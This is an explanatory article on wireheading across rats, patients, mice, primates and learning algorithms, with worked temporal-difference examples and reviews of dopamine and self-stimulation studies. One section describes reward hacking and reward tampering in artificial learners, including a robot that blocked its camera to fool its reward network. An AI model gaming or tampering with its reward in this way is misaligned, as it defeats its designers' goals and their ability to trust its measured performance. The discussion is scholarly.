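# Wireheading in people, animals and artificial learners: pursuing signals of reward and failing to stop

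## Reward, prediction of reward, and search by small steps

Wireheading means raising one's own reward signal by acting directly on whatever produces or measures it, instead of doing what the signal stands for. The name refers to a wire in the head. Rats with an electrode in certain parts of the brain will press a bar to send current through it, and often prefer this to food. People who take drugs or collect points online show milder, related behaviour, as do computer programs that find an unintended way to a high score. Computer scientists use a wider term, reward hacking, for getting a high reward in any way that defeats the reward's purpose.

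A learner can stay at such a substitute for two different reasons. The substitute may bring more of the learner's own reward than any other course open to it. Or another course would bring more, but the learner's way of searching never leads there. The behaviour can look the same from outside in both cases. Telling them apart requires some concepts, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from trial, error and reward.

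### Predicting reward

A *reward* is a signal that strengthens or weakens the behaviour that came before it. In animals it often goes together with pleasure, but the two are not the same. For a program it is a number. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A *policy* is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each situation. It is often probabilistic, so the learner might go left seven times in ten and right the other three.

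A good policy is one with a high return. The trouble is that most of the return still lies in the future when the learner has to choose. Many learners therefore carry a *reward predictor*, which the technical literature calls a value function. It is a learned estimate, V(s), of the reward to come from situation s, and the learner corrects it after every step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

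Here s is the situation the learner has just left, s′ the one it has entered, r the reward it received on the way, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. δ (delta) is the *prediction error*, the difference between an old guess, V(s), and a slightly better-informed one, r + γV(s′), which uses what the learner has just observed. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) traces the rule to the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns only when it is surprised. That model compared prediction and reward once per trial. The newer rule adds the term γV(s′), so an unexpected sign of coming reward can produce an error before any reward has arrived.

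A worked example shows the effect. A light comes on at an unpredictable moment and then goes off. After a short pause, food worth 16 units arrives. Let γ be 1 and α be one half, and let both predictions, V(light) and V(pause), start at zero. Between trials the prediction stays at zero because nothing signals when the next light will come on.

On the first trial, no value changes until the food comes. The error is then 16 + 0 − 0 = 16, and the learner adds half of it to V(pause), which becomes 8. On the second trial, when the light goes off, the learner passes from a situation worth 0 to one worth 8. No food has arrived yet, but the error is 0 + 8 − 0 = 8, and V(light) rises to 4. When the food comes, the error is only 16 + 0 − 8 = 8.

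| Trial | Error as light comes on | Error as light goes off | Error as food arrives | V(light) afterwards | V(pause) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 15.5 |
| After many | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Learning moves the surprise to the earliest event that predicts the food, but the three errors in each row still add up to 16. If the food fails to come after learning, the error when it was due is 0 − 16 = −16. With γ at 0.9 the pattern is the same, except that the final error at the light is about 13.

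In many learners δ also adjusts the policy, so that an action followed by a positive error becomes more likely. A signal of reward can therefore strengthen the actions that produce it. If pressing a lever turns on the light, the positive error at the light will strengthen lever-pressing, even though the light itself is not food.

### Does dopamine carry the error?

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this formula with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. The neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger long associated with reward. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. Several days later, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing fell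 below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. These three results correspond to the first row of the table, the last row, and the −16. Each response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons. The bursts were also much alike for juice and for a piece of apple, as expected if the signal carries a single number.

Later work found a closer match. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013), dopamine neurons recorded during a task with several successive rewards followed the formula quantitatively, rising and falling with the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. An experiment on a phenomenon called blocking adds causal evidence. If a rat already knows that a light means food, and the experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food is fully predicted and δ is zero. Dudhabhate and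 Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially stimulated dopamine neurons. This was enough to undo the blocking, and the rats learned as if δ had been positive.

This reading is still disputed, more so in the last few years. Some of the objections are about detail. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many show nothing like δ. The time course also fits poorly. In the table, the error at the light grows as the error at the food shrinks, but in the mice studied in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017), the dopamine response to the reward fell within a single session while the response to the predictive odour took weeks to build.

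A more basic objection is that dopamine bursts may not teach animals the value of cues. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers triggered dopamine bursts while rats were learning. Under the formula, the cues before the burst should have gained value, but they did not. The rats instead learned which event followed which, even when neither event had any value to them.

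Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) studied the learning rate, α, in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and then gave them sugar water, with gaps of either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The mice with short gaps needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in anticipation, while those with long gaps needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 pairings with short gaps and 3.6 with long ones. When the gap was ten times as long, the mice learned about ten times as much from each pairing, so total learning time hardly differed. The formula can accommodate this result if α grows with the gap, but it doesn't predict it. Burke and colleagues prefer a theory in which learning runs backwards from the reward to whatever cue preceded it.

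The defenders also have new evidence. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) trained mice without any natural reward. After one of two odours, they usually stimulated the animals' dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a region at the base of the forebrain. Dopamine release gradually came to rise at the odour and dip when the stimulation did not follow, though both responses were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water. The team then directly stimulated one class of neurons in that region in untrained animals, and the dopamine neurons responded roughly to the *change* in that input, which is the V(s′) − V(s) part of the formula. From the response, they also estimated a discount that reduces the value of a reward one second away by about half. In interviews for Mesa's *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired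 into dopamine circuit* (2026), the Princeton neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw took the result as support for the standard model, while Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the backward-looking theory, said it does not rule his theory out.

Researchers also disagree about experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues, who varied how reliably a cue went with reward. Extra rewards weakened the original association more when they came with no cue than when they came with a different cue. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) treats these results as reaffirming the formula. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls that conclusion premature because mice may come to treat two cues for the same reward as one, which would protect the association under either theory.

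Researchers agree on the firing pattern, which Dudhabhate and Costa count among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they disagree about what the firing computes. An account of drug-taking or self-stimulation is therefore better supported if it assumes only that a burst of firing changes later behaviour than if it also depends on the exact equation.

### Climbing by small steps

A learner with a perfectly good reward signal can still end up in a poor place. *Hill-climbing*, or local search, means improving by small changes and keeping each change only if it does better at once. Suppose six ways of behaving stand in a row, each a small change away from its neighbours, and pay as follows:

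5, 4, 3, 4, 7, 9

A climber that starts at the 5 tries the next place, finds 4, and goes back, so it never reaches the 9. The 5 is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves on it, though a distant behaviour would be better. To get past the dip, the climber would have to accept 4, 3 and 4 before finding the 7, or jump four places at once. A climber that starts at the second 4 reaches the top in two steps. A learner's settled behaviour therefore doesn't show that nothing better was available, because the learner may only have started on the wrong side of a dip.

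Many artificial learners climb by a method called policy gradient. The learner acts at the frequencies its policy sets, then makes the actions that paid better than average slightly more likely. Take two actions, A paying 5 and B paying 9, and let the policy choose B with probability p. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, which sets p through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. The expected return is 5(1 − p) + 9p, and its slope as θ changes is

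4p(1 − p)

When p is one half, the slope is 1. When p is 0.01 it is about 0.04, and when p is 0.0001 it is about 0.0004. The slope shrinks because the learner rarely tries B, even though B's reward hasn't changed. In practice the learner has to estimate the slope from samples, which makes the problem worse. If p is 0.001, a batch of a hundred tries has about a one in ten chance of including B, and a batch without B gives no information about B's reward.

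In that example the slope points toward the better course, so a patient learner would eventually reach it. The slope can point the wrong way if the reward dips in between. Suppose the better course needs two changes of habit together: making neither gives a reward of 5, making only one gives 3, and making both gives 9. If the learner makes each change independently with probability q, its expected return is 5 − 4q + 8q², with slope 16q − 4. The slope is negative whenever q is below a quarter. The learner then makes each change less and less often until it makes neither, although every adjustment is a correct response to the reward it is getting. Chance discovery doesn't help much either, because at q = 0.05 the learner makes both changes only once in four hundred tries on average, but makes just one, for a reward of 3, in nearly one try out of ten.

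A learner can be "local" in two senses. It is local *in time* if it judges options by their immediate reward, and local *in behaviour* if it tries only small changes. The climber stuck at 5 is local in behaviour, even if the six numbers are long-run returns that it measures without error. A learner that is local in time might be free to jump to any option but count only today's reward. Suppose one option gives 5 every day, and another gives 3 a day for ten days and 9 a day after that. However often the learner tries the second option, it will go back to the first each time. Subramanian and colleagues warn more generally that taking the largest reward at each step may not produce the largest return. Psychologists call a closely related habit in people melioration, which means choosing whichever option currently gives more reward.

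Short-sightedness and too little exploration need different remedies. Raising γ makes a learner give more weight to future reward but doesn't make it explore more, while increasing exploration doesn't change how much weight it gives the future. The two problems can also make each other worse, because a reward predictor learns only from experience. V(s) keeps its initial value in situations the policy never visits, so a learner that explores little will also have poor estimates of long-run reward.

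### Goal, reward and prediction

The purpose behind a learner, the reward it receives and the reward it predicts are separate things. In animals, evolution takes the place of a designer, and reward mechanisms spread because they tended to help survival and reproduction. In machines, as Schultz and colleagues remark, design goals determine what serves as reward. Occasionally a designer can specify the goal exactly. For chess, Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Most purposes can't be specified exactly, so the designer uses a *proxy*, a measurable substitute that can rise without serving the goal.

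A learner's prediction of reward can differ from the reward it receives. The error δ will correct the prediction, at least in the situations the learner visits. It will not correct a mismatch between the reward and the intended goal, because its formula contains r and V but no term for that goal.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define the second gap in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot gets a point for the attic only, it scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If it gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, although the kitchen still earns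 nothing. This result depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every probabilistic policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

They add that some known examples of hacking are not optimal even by the proxy. A program may find one crude trick and keep using it although a better-scoring one exists, just as the climber stays at 5. Reward hacking is therefore compatible with either explanation of why a learner persists.

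Some designers have a program learn the proxy from people. In an approach that Van Roy credits to Christiano and colleagues (2017), people look at pairs of short clips of behaviour and pick the one they prefer, and a neural network learns to assign rewards that would explain their choices. Engineers often call this network a "reward predictor", a term also used for V, but it predicts human judgement, and its output becomes the reward r from which another program learns. Experience can correct V's mistakes about reward, whereas a mistake in the network makes the reward itself faulty. In one of the original experiments, with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained program climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. Van Roy explains that people had preferred clips that showed progress towards the key, and that the network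 had assigned reward to the progress itself.

Wireheading is an extreme case of the same mismatch between goal and reward, in which the learner manipulates the source of the reward signal. A cleaning robot that cleans the attic and neglects the rest of the house is hacking its reward, whereas a robot that writes a high number into the memory cell storing its score is wireheading.

Authors disagree on where wireheading ends and other forms of reward hacking begin. The nearest technical term is reward tampering, which Skalse and colleagues use for corrupting the process that generates the reward, for instance by interfering with sensors or with the memory that stores it. They class it as a special case of reward hacking. Leike and colleagues (2018) distinguish it from "reward gaming", in which a learner gets undeserved reward without tampering with anything. Skalse and colleagues find that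 boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering, and an agent that tampered anyway would then be breaking an ordinary rule. One of their examples is hard to classify. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, in a way that tricked the network that supplied its reward. It changed the picture that reached the camera and the network without altering either, so whether this counts as wireheading depends on how much of the scene one considers part of the measuring instrument.

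## Rats and people with electrodes in the reward system

An electrode in the brain is a simpler case than the robot that blocked its camera. The current reaches the reward system without passing through the eyes, tongue or stomach, so an animal can get the signal without any of the things it normally stands for. James Olds and Peter Milner found this by accident at McGill University in 1953. In a 1956 article quoted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalled that he had set out to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), a rat was wandering in an open enclosure while Olds used a hand-held button to send brief shocks through its electrode, and he noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last shock.

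### Rats at the lever

Olds and Milner then put rats in a box with a lever that switched on the current. According to Olds, the first rat learned within minutes to stimulate itself about once every five seconds. When he cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

The formal report was Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Each rat had three hours with the lever connected and half an hour with it disconnected. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the score depended on whether the rat had pressed at least once in each 30-second interval. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus. They scored 75 to 92 per cent with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off, according to revision notes in SimpleStudy's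 *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. The scores measure how steadily the rats pressed, not how fast, since one press every half-minute would score 100. The experiment was also small, with 15 rats, seven of them with rewarding sites, according to a student diagram on Coggle. At other sites the current had no effect, or the rats avoided it. Olds and Milner nevertheless wrote that the current had an extreme hold over the septal animals' behaviour, perhaps stronger than that of any reward earlier experimenters had given to animals.

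Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, surveyed 76 electrode sites, which he had tried to spread at random through the midbrain and forebrain. Rats worked for the current at 36 of them, avoided it at 11 and were indifferent at the other 29. Without current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. Rats with an electrode at a rewarding site pressed at least 200 times an hour. The rate was often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and the highest rates, near 7,000, came from a site in the midbrain. Rats could differ even at a single site, and Gardner, in *Individual Differences in Effect of Septal Stimulation on Escape*, sorted them into those that sought septal stimulation and those that escaped from it.

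Olds worried that the rats weren't seeking the current, and that a small box with a pedal produced some kind of compulsion. So he put the current at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on day one, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. Before those later runs they had received no current that day, so they must have been running towards something they remembered. In another test a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach a second lever for three more. Well-fed rats crossed for the current at shock levels that stopped rats that hadn't eaten for a day from running for food.

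Work with mice supports the same reading. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice pressed a lever to activate their dopamine neurons directly. They pressed faster when each stimulation required more presses. When the rule was reversed, so that stimulation came only if they held off pressing, all of them soon pressed less, which a mouse locked into the movement of pressing would not have done.

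The current also seems to act on the systems that handle ordinary rewards. At some of Olds's sites, hungry rats pressed more than full ones, and at others, castrated males pressed more after an injection of testosterone. At the sites that hunger affected most, testosterone tended to reduce pressing. Stimulation in the outer part of the posterior hypothalamus made rats eat more, and rats usually pressed at very high rates for current through the same electrodes. This was hard to reconcile with the theory of the time, which held that a reward works by reducing a drive such as hunger, because the rats were working for a current that made them eat and may have made them hungrier.

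### Current or food

In Olds's long runs, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could, which was about a day. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down much sooner. One rat with a septal electrode, the placement that had made the effect famous, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it could press for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it could press for 24 hours. These runs don't show rats pressing until they starved, as a popular account claims they did.

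Rats did starve in a different experiment. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one session a day, about an hour long, with a lever for food and a lever for current. The rats could eat only during this session. Some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent it on the current and lost weight until they starved. A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had made current and food available around the clock for about three weeks. Their rats pressed at a high average rate, but they also ate, slept and kept their weight. The popular claim is therefore true of some rats with certain electrode sites and very little time to eat each day, but false of rats with a lever in general.

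The short session matters because time spent on one reward is lost to the other. Suppose a rat presses 5,000 times an hour and could stay alive by eating for a quarter of the session. Eating would mean about 1,250 fewer stimulations a day, but the rat would get thousands more on every day that it would otherwise have been dead, and Olds found that rats kept up their rates for months. So even if the rat cared only about current, eating would have been the better policy. The starving rats are an example of choosing a substitute that is worse in the long run by the learner's own measure. They probably kept pressing because they were short-sighted, since the current arrives within a second, while the harm from missed meals builds up over days. Too little exploration is a less likely explanation, because the rats had pressed the food lever many times before and knew what it did.

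The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction that drew on these experiments. Larry Niven used "wirehead" in a 1969 novella, *Death by Ecstasy*, for a person with an implant that sends current to the brain's pleasure centre. In his stories wireheads usually die because they neglect their basic needs. He explains their condition by citing the strongest version of the rat results, in which rats pressed a lever and ignored food until they died. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied the term to programs that seize control of their own reward signal.

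### What patients reported

Unlike rats, a few people have been able to describe the effect of the current. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. In 1963 he reported on two men who carried a small unit with three buttons, each wired to a different part of the brain. One had narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep. He preferred the button wired to the septal region and said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm. He said he pressed it often to try to reach the orgasm, but he never could, and he found this frustrating. The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button connected to the thalamus, although it made him irritable. He said it made him feel he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to try to grasp it.

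In 1972 Heath reported that his best-known patient, whom he called B-19, described pleasure, alertness and warmth, pressed the stimulator's button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and protested whenever the staff took the device away.

These reports are hard to use as evidence. B-19 was a 24-year-old with a history of depression and drug use, and Heath was using the stimulation to try to change his sexual orientation, for which he also hired a sex worker. A patient in that position had reasons to tell his doctor what the doctor hoped to hear. Heath already believed that septal activity was the basis of pleasure, and no independent observer checked what patients felt when they did not know whether the current was on. The psychologist Alan Baumeister reviewed the Tulane programme in 2000 and concluded that the experiments had no scientific or clinical justification. They wronged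 the patients, and their lack of justification also means that no one can properly repeat them.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a later case, a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, though no orgasm, and she came to use it compulsively. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces part of the case report. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Over two years of compulsive use, she had attacks of anxiety and long spells of almost complete inactivity. At times she begged to have her access limited, then demanded the stimulator back after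 a short break.

Portenoy concluded that the case establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. A single case can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens or whether her pain, her history or the exact position of the electrode made her unusual. Still, her request for limits is hard to reconcile with the idea that the device simply gave her the best life she could imagine, because at least some of the time she judged that she would be better off without it, yet went back to it.

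### Wanting and liking

The frustrated patients fit a distinction that the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson developed from the late 1980s on. *Liking* is the pleasure of receiving a reward. *Wanting*, which they also call incentive salience, is the pull of a reward, or of a sign of it, that draws an animal's attention and makes it approach and work. The two usually occur together, so everyday language hardly separates them. Berridge and Robinson argue that the two depend on different brain systems, and that dopamine mainly serves wanting.

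To test this they needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard an animal works, so they used facial reactions to taste. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids, even when an experimenter puts the liquid straight into the mouth. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson used a toxin to destroy most of the dopamine fibres in rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating by themselves and would have starved next to their food, but their faces reacted as before when sugar touched their tongues. They still seemed to like food, even though they no longer wanted it.

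In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens of rats. When a light that had been paired with sugar came on, the rats worked much harder for sugar than they did without the drug. The drug did not make their facial reactions to sugar more positive.

In 1991, in the experiment closest to Olds's work with rats, Berridge and Valenstein made rats eat by stimulating the lateral hypothalamus through electrodes. If the current worked by making food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more. Instead, during stimulation they reacted to sugar about as positively as before and showed somewhat more of the reactions that normally go with a bad taste. The current made them eat, apparently without making them enjoy the food more than usual.

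The claim that self-stimulation is mostly wanting is an inference, because a rat's face shows its reaction to a taste but not to an electric current. A facial reaction may also occur without any conscious pleasure. But the experiments do show that an animal's constant pressing doesn't prove that the current feels wonderful. The rate of pressing measures how strongly the current makes the animal press again, and this can be high when the pleasure is small or absent. Berridge has suggested that even B-19 may have wanted the current more than he liked it, since the reports contain much more about his eagerness to press than about intense pleasure. Portenoy's patient did report pleasure, so her case is not one of wanting alone.

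The rate of a single response can mislead even as a measure of wanting. In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018) let mice turn on a laser that stimulated one of two classes of neuron, D1 or D2. The mice turned it on by touching a metal spout in one task and by going to a particular place in the other. Those with the laser on D1 neurons worked intensely for it in both tasks. Those with the laser on D2 neurons touched the spout a fair number of times but did not seek out the place, and a few came to avoid it.

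### Mice that keep going under punishment

*Optogenetics* has largely replaced electrodes in such experiments because it can target one kind of cell, whereas an electrode excites every cell near its tip. A virus gives the chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, and light from an optical fibre then makes them fire. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) stimulated dopamine neurons this way in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that supplies the nucleus accumbens with dopamine. Mice could earn up to 80 stimulations in a two-hour session by pressing a lever, and after training they usually took all 80 within the first hour. A month after the last session, they still pressed eagerly when the lever produced only the cue light that used to accompany the stimulation.

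Pascoli and colleagues then ran four sessions in which every third stimulation came with a half-second foot shock, after a warning signal. They counted a mouse as persisting if it gave up less than 20 per cent of its stimulations, and as stopping if it gave up more than 80 per cent. They ran the same test with cocaine and with sugar. Two groups repeated the stimulation test in 2026, with some changes.

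| Test | Reward | Persisted | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascoli and colleagues, 2015 | Dopamine stimulation | 23 of 34 | 10 | 1 |
| The same | Cocaine | 5 of 22 | 16 | 1 |
| The same | Sugar | 0 of 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026 | Dopamine stimulation | 52 of 124 | 72 | none |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Dopamine stimulation | 30 to 50 per cent | 50 to 70 per cent | none |

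The zero for sugar was expected, because the team had set the shock at a level that would stop mice from pressing for sugar. The mice were also not hungry. The comparison shows that direct stimulation can outweigh a shock that sugar cannot, but a starving mouse might well have put up with the same shock for food.

The share of animals that persists varies with the details of the experiment. The larger experiment, in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026), used a slightly stronger shock and sorted every mouse into one of two groups. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used a method that left no middle group. In all three studies, a substantial share of the animals stopped, even though they had all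 learned to work for the stimulation and it acted directly on their dopamine neurons.

Differences in pain sensitivity or willingness to work do not seem to explain why some mice persisted and others stopped. Yang and colleagues found that persisting mice tolerated a hot plate for as long as the others, and that both groups gave up at about the same point when each stimulation required more and more work. The 2015 study also found no difference in pain or in willingness to work. Large genetic differences cannot explain it either, since the mice in the 2026 choice experiments were nearly identical genetically. The persisters' earlier behavior did differ, however. In 2015, the mice that later persisted made more useless presses in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and getting it, and this impatience grew during training. Yang's persisters had taken more stimulations before punishment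 began.

Changes in the brain can also make persisting mice stop, or make mice that had stopped start again. The orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal cortex just above the eyes, was more excitable in persisting mice. When the 2015 team used a drug to quieten it, 5 of 16 mice persisted, and 14 of the same 16 did so later without the drug. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) traced the effect to this region's connections to the dorsal striatum, which helps to select actions. Strengthening these connections made mice that had stopped pressing start to press compulsively, and weakening them in persisting mice had the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues found that the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in reacting to threats, responded less to the shock in persisting mice. When they suppressed it, the number of persisting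 mice rose from 6 to 16 of 20.

These mice could only take the stimulation or go without. In the 2026 study, Pascoli and colleagues also offered mice an alternative, a drop of tasty fat solution. When the stimulation was weak, 27 of 68 mice preferred the fat, 28 had no clear preference, and 13 preferred the stimulation. When each press delivered fifteen times as many bursts, many of them switched to the stimulation, but 6 of 27 mice still chose the fat. In another group, all 27 mice preferred the strong stimulation, but 18 switched to the fat when the stimulation carried a risk of shock. Of the mice that had persisted under punishment when they had no alternative, 10 to 15 per cent chose the fat when it was available.

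The team measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The burst after the stimulation was about equally large in all the mice and did not predict what they chose, but the burst at the cue for each reward did. After the shocks began, the response to the stimulation cue tended to fall in the mice that switched and stay high in those that did not. Pascoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the persisting mice failed to update the value of the stimulation. It could also mean that they had updated it correctly and the shock mattered little to them. If a mouse values three stimulations more than it dislikes one brief shock, persisting is its best policy and there is no failure of learning to explain. The weak response in the superior colliculus of Yang's persisting mice fits this second explanation at least as well as the first.

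Another 500 or more trials over four weeks did not increase the dopamine response to the cue, and the mice that had been undecided moved slightly towards the fat. These results count against the simple idea that repetition makes stimulation irresistible. The laser forces a dopamine burst however well the mouse predicts it, so the prediction-error formula implies that the cue's value should have kept growing.

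Researchers also disagree about whether animals that keep pressing the lever despite shocks are pursuing a goal or acting out of habit. Lüscher describes both views in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*. The laser experiments suggest that the frontal cortex gains influence, as if the animal were pursuing the stimulation as a goal and accepting the shock. Much of the evidence from human and animal addiction instead suggests that the frontal cortex loses control and the behavior becomes habitual. A goal-directed animal should stop once the stimulation is no longer worth the shock to it, whereas a habitual one could keep pressing.

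## Tokens, cues and shaping rewards: how a sign of reward becomes a reward

A month after their last stimulation, the mice that Pascoli and colleagues had trained still pressed eagerly for a cue light alone. The light had become a *learned reinforcer* (also called a secondary or conditioned reinforcer), which acts as a reward because it used to predict one.

In the earlier example, where a light predicts food worth 16 units, V(light) ends at 16. A lever press that turns on the light therefore produces an error of +16 before any food arrives. Now suppose the food stops, with α still one half and γ still 1.

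| Trial without food | Error as light comes on | Error as light goes off | Error when food was due | V(light) afterwards | V(pause) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | −16 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | −8 | −8 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | −8 | −4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | −6 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |

For a few trials the light still rewards the lever press, even though the three errors in each row add up to zero. The light's value then fades, and a smaller α would only slow this down. An accurate predictor should therefore stop valuing a sign that no longer predicts reward, and the animal should stop working for it. Some animals do roughly this, but others keep handling, pecking or chasing a sign even when they lose food by doing so.

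### Chimpanzees working for poker chips

In the 1930s John Wolfe, at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology, trained six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave one grape for each. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), the chimpanzees had been less interested in the chips than in toys until they could exchange the chips for grapes. Wolfe then gave them a second machine, which released a chip each time they lifted a weighted handle. They worked for chips as readily as for grapes. A male called Moos got 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle, and brushed them to the floor to save time.

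The chimpanzees differed in how long they would wait to spend a chip. Moos and a female called Bimba worked for chips that they could not spend until the next day, whereas a male called Velt stopped working if he had to wait an hour. The value of a chip still depended on what it could buy. Thirsty animals chose red chips, which bought water, over chips that bought grapes. When Wolfe gave Moos 30 chips before a session, he lifted the handle only 13 times, although he nearly always lifted it at least 100 times when he started with none.

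Wolfe also scattered brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. At first the chimpanzees grabbed slugs and chips alike. Within a few days even the slowest of them took only chips, and none would lift the handle for slugs. This shows how quickly the animals learned to tell good tokens from bad ones. It is slightly different from a good token losing its value, because the slugs had never bought anything, but it is still what one would expect from the table. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's work, along with a 1937 study in which Cowles used tokens as the incentive for learning, as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they do to the food it buys.

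A capuchin monkey called Trader exchanged chips of different colours for fruit, peanuts and bread, but sometimes handed over yellow chips, which were worth nothing. He usually did this just after eating a lot of his favourite food, when he lost little by wasting a trade.

### Pigs, raccoons and coins

Keller and Marian Breland were psychologists who trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species for shows, zoos and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that had to drop coins into a metal box to get food. It quickly learned to pick up a single coin but had some trouble letting go. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, and kept lowering them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands, who had expected training with tokens to be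 easy, gave up the exhibit.

Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each portion of food. They did this fast and neatly at first. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Making a pig hungrier strengthened this habit. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day.

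The starving rats in Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment received electric current when they pressed the lever instead of eating, whereas the pig received nothing for delaying its food. Short-sightedness and too little exploration, the two usual reasons for persisting with a bad policy, don't explain the pig's behaviour either. A short-sighted pig would have carried the coin straight to the bank, since that brought the food sooner, and this pig had already done so many times.

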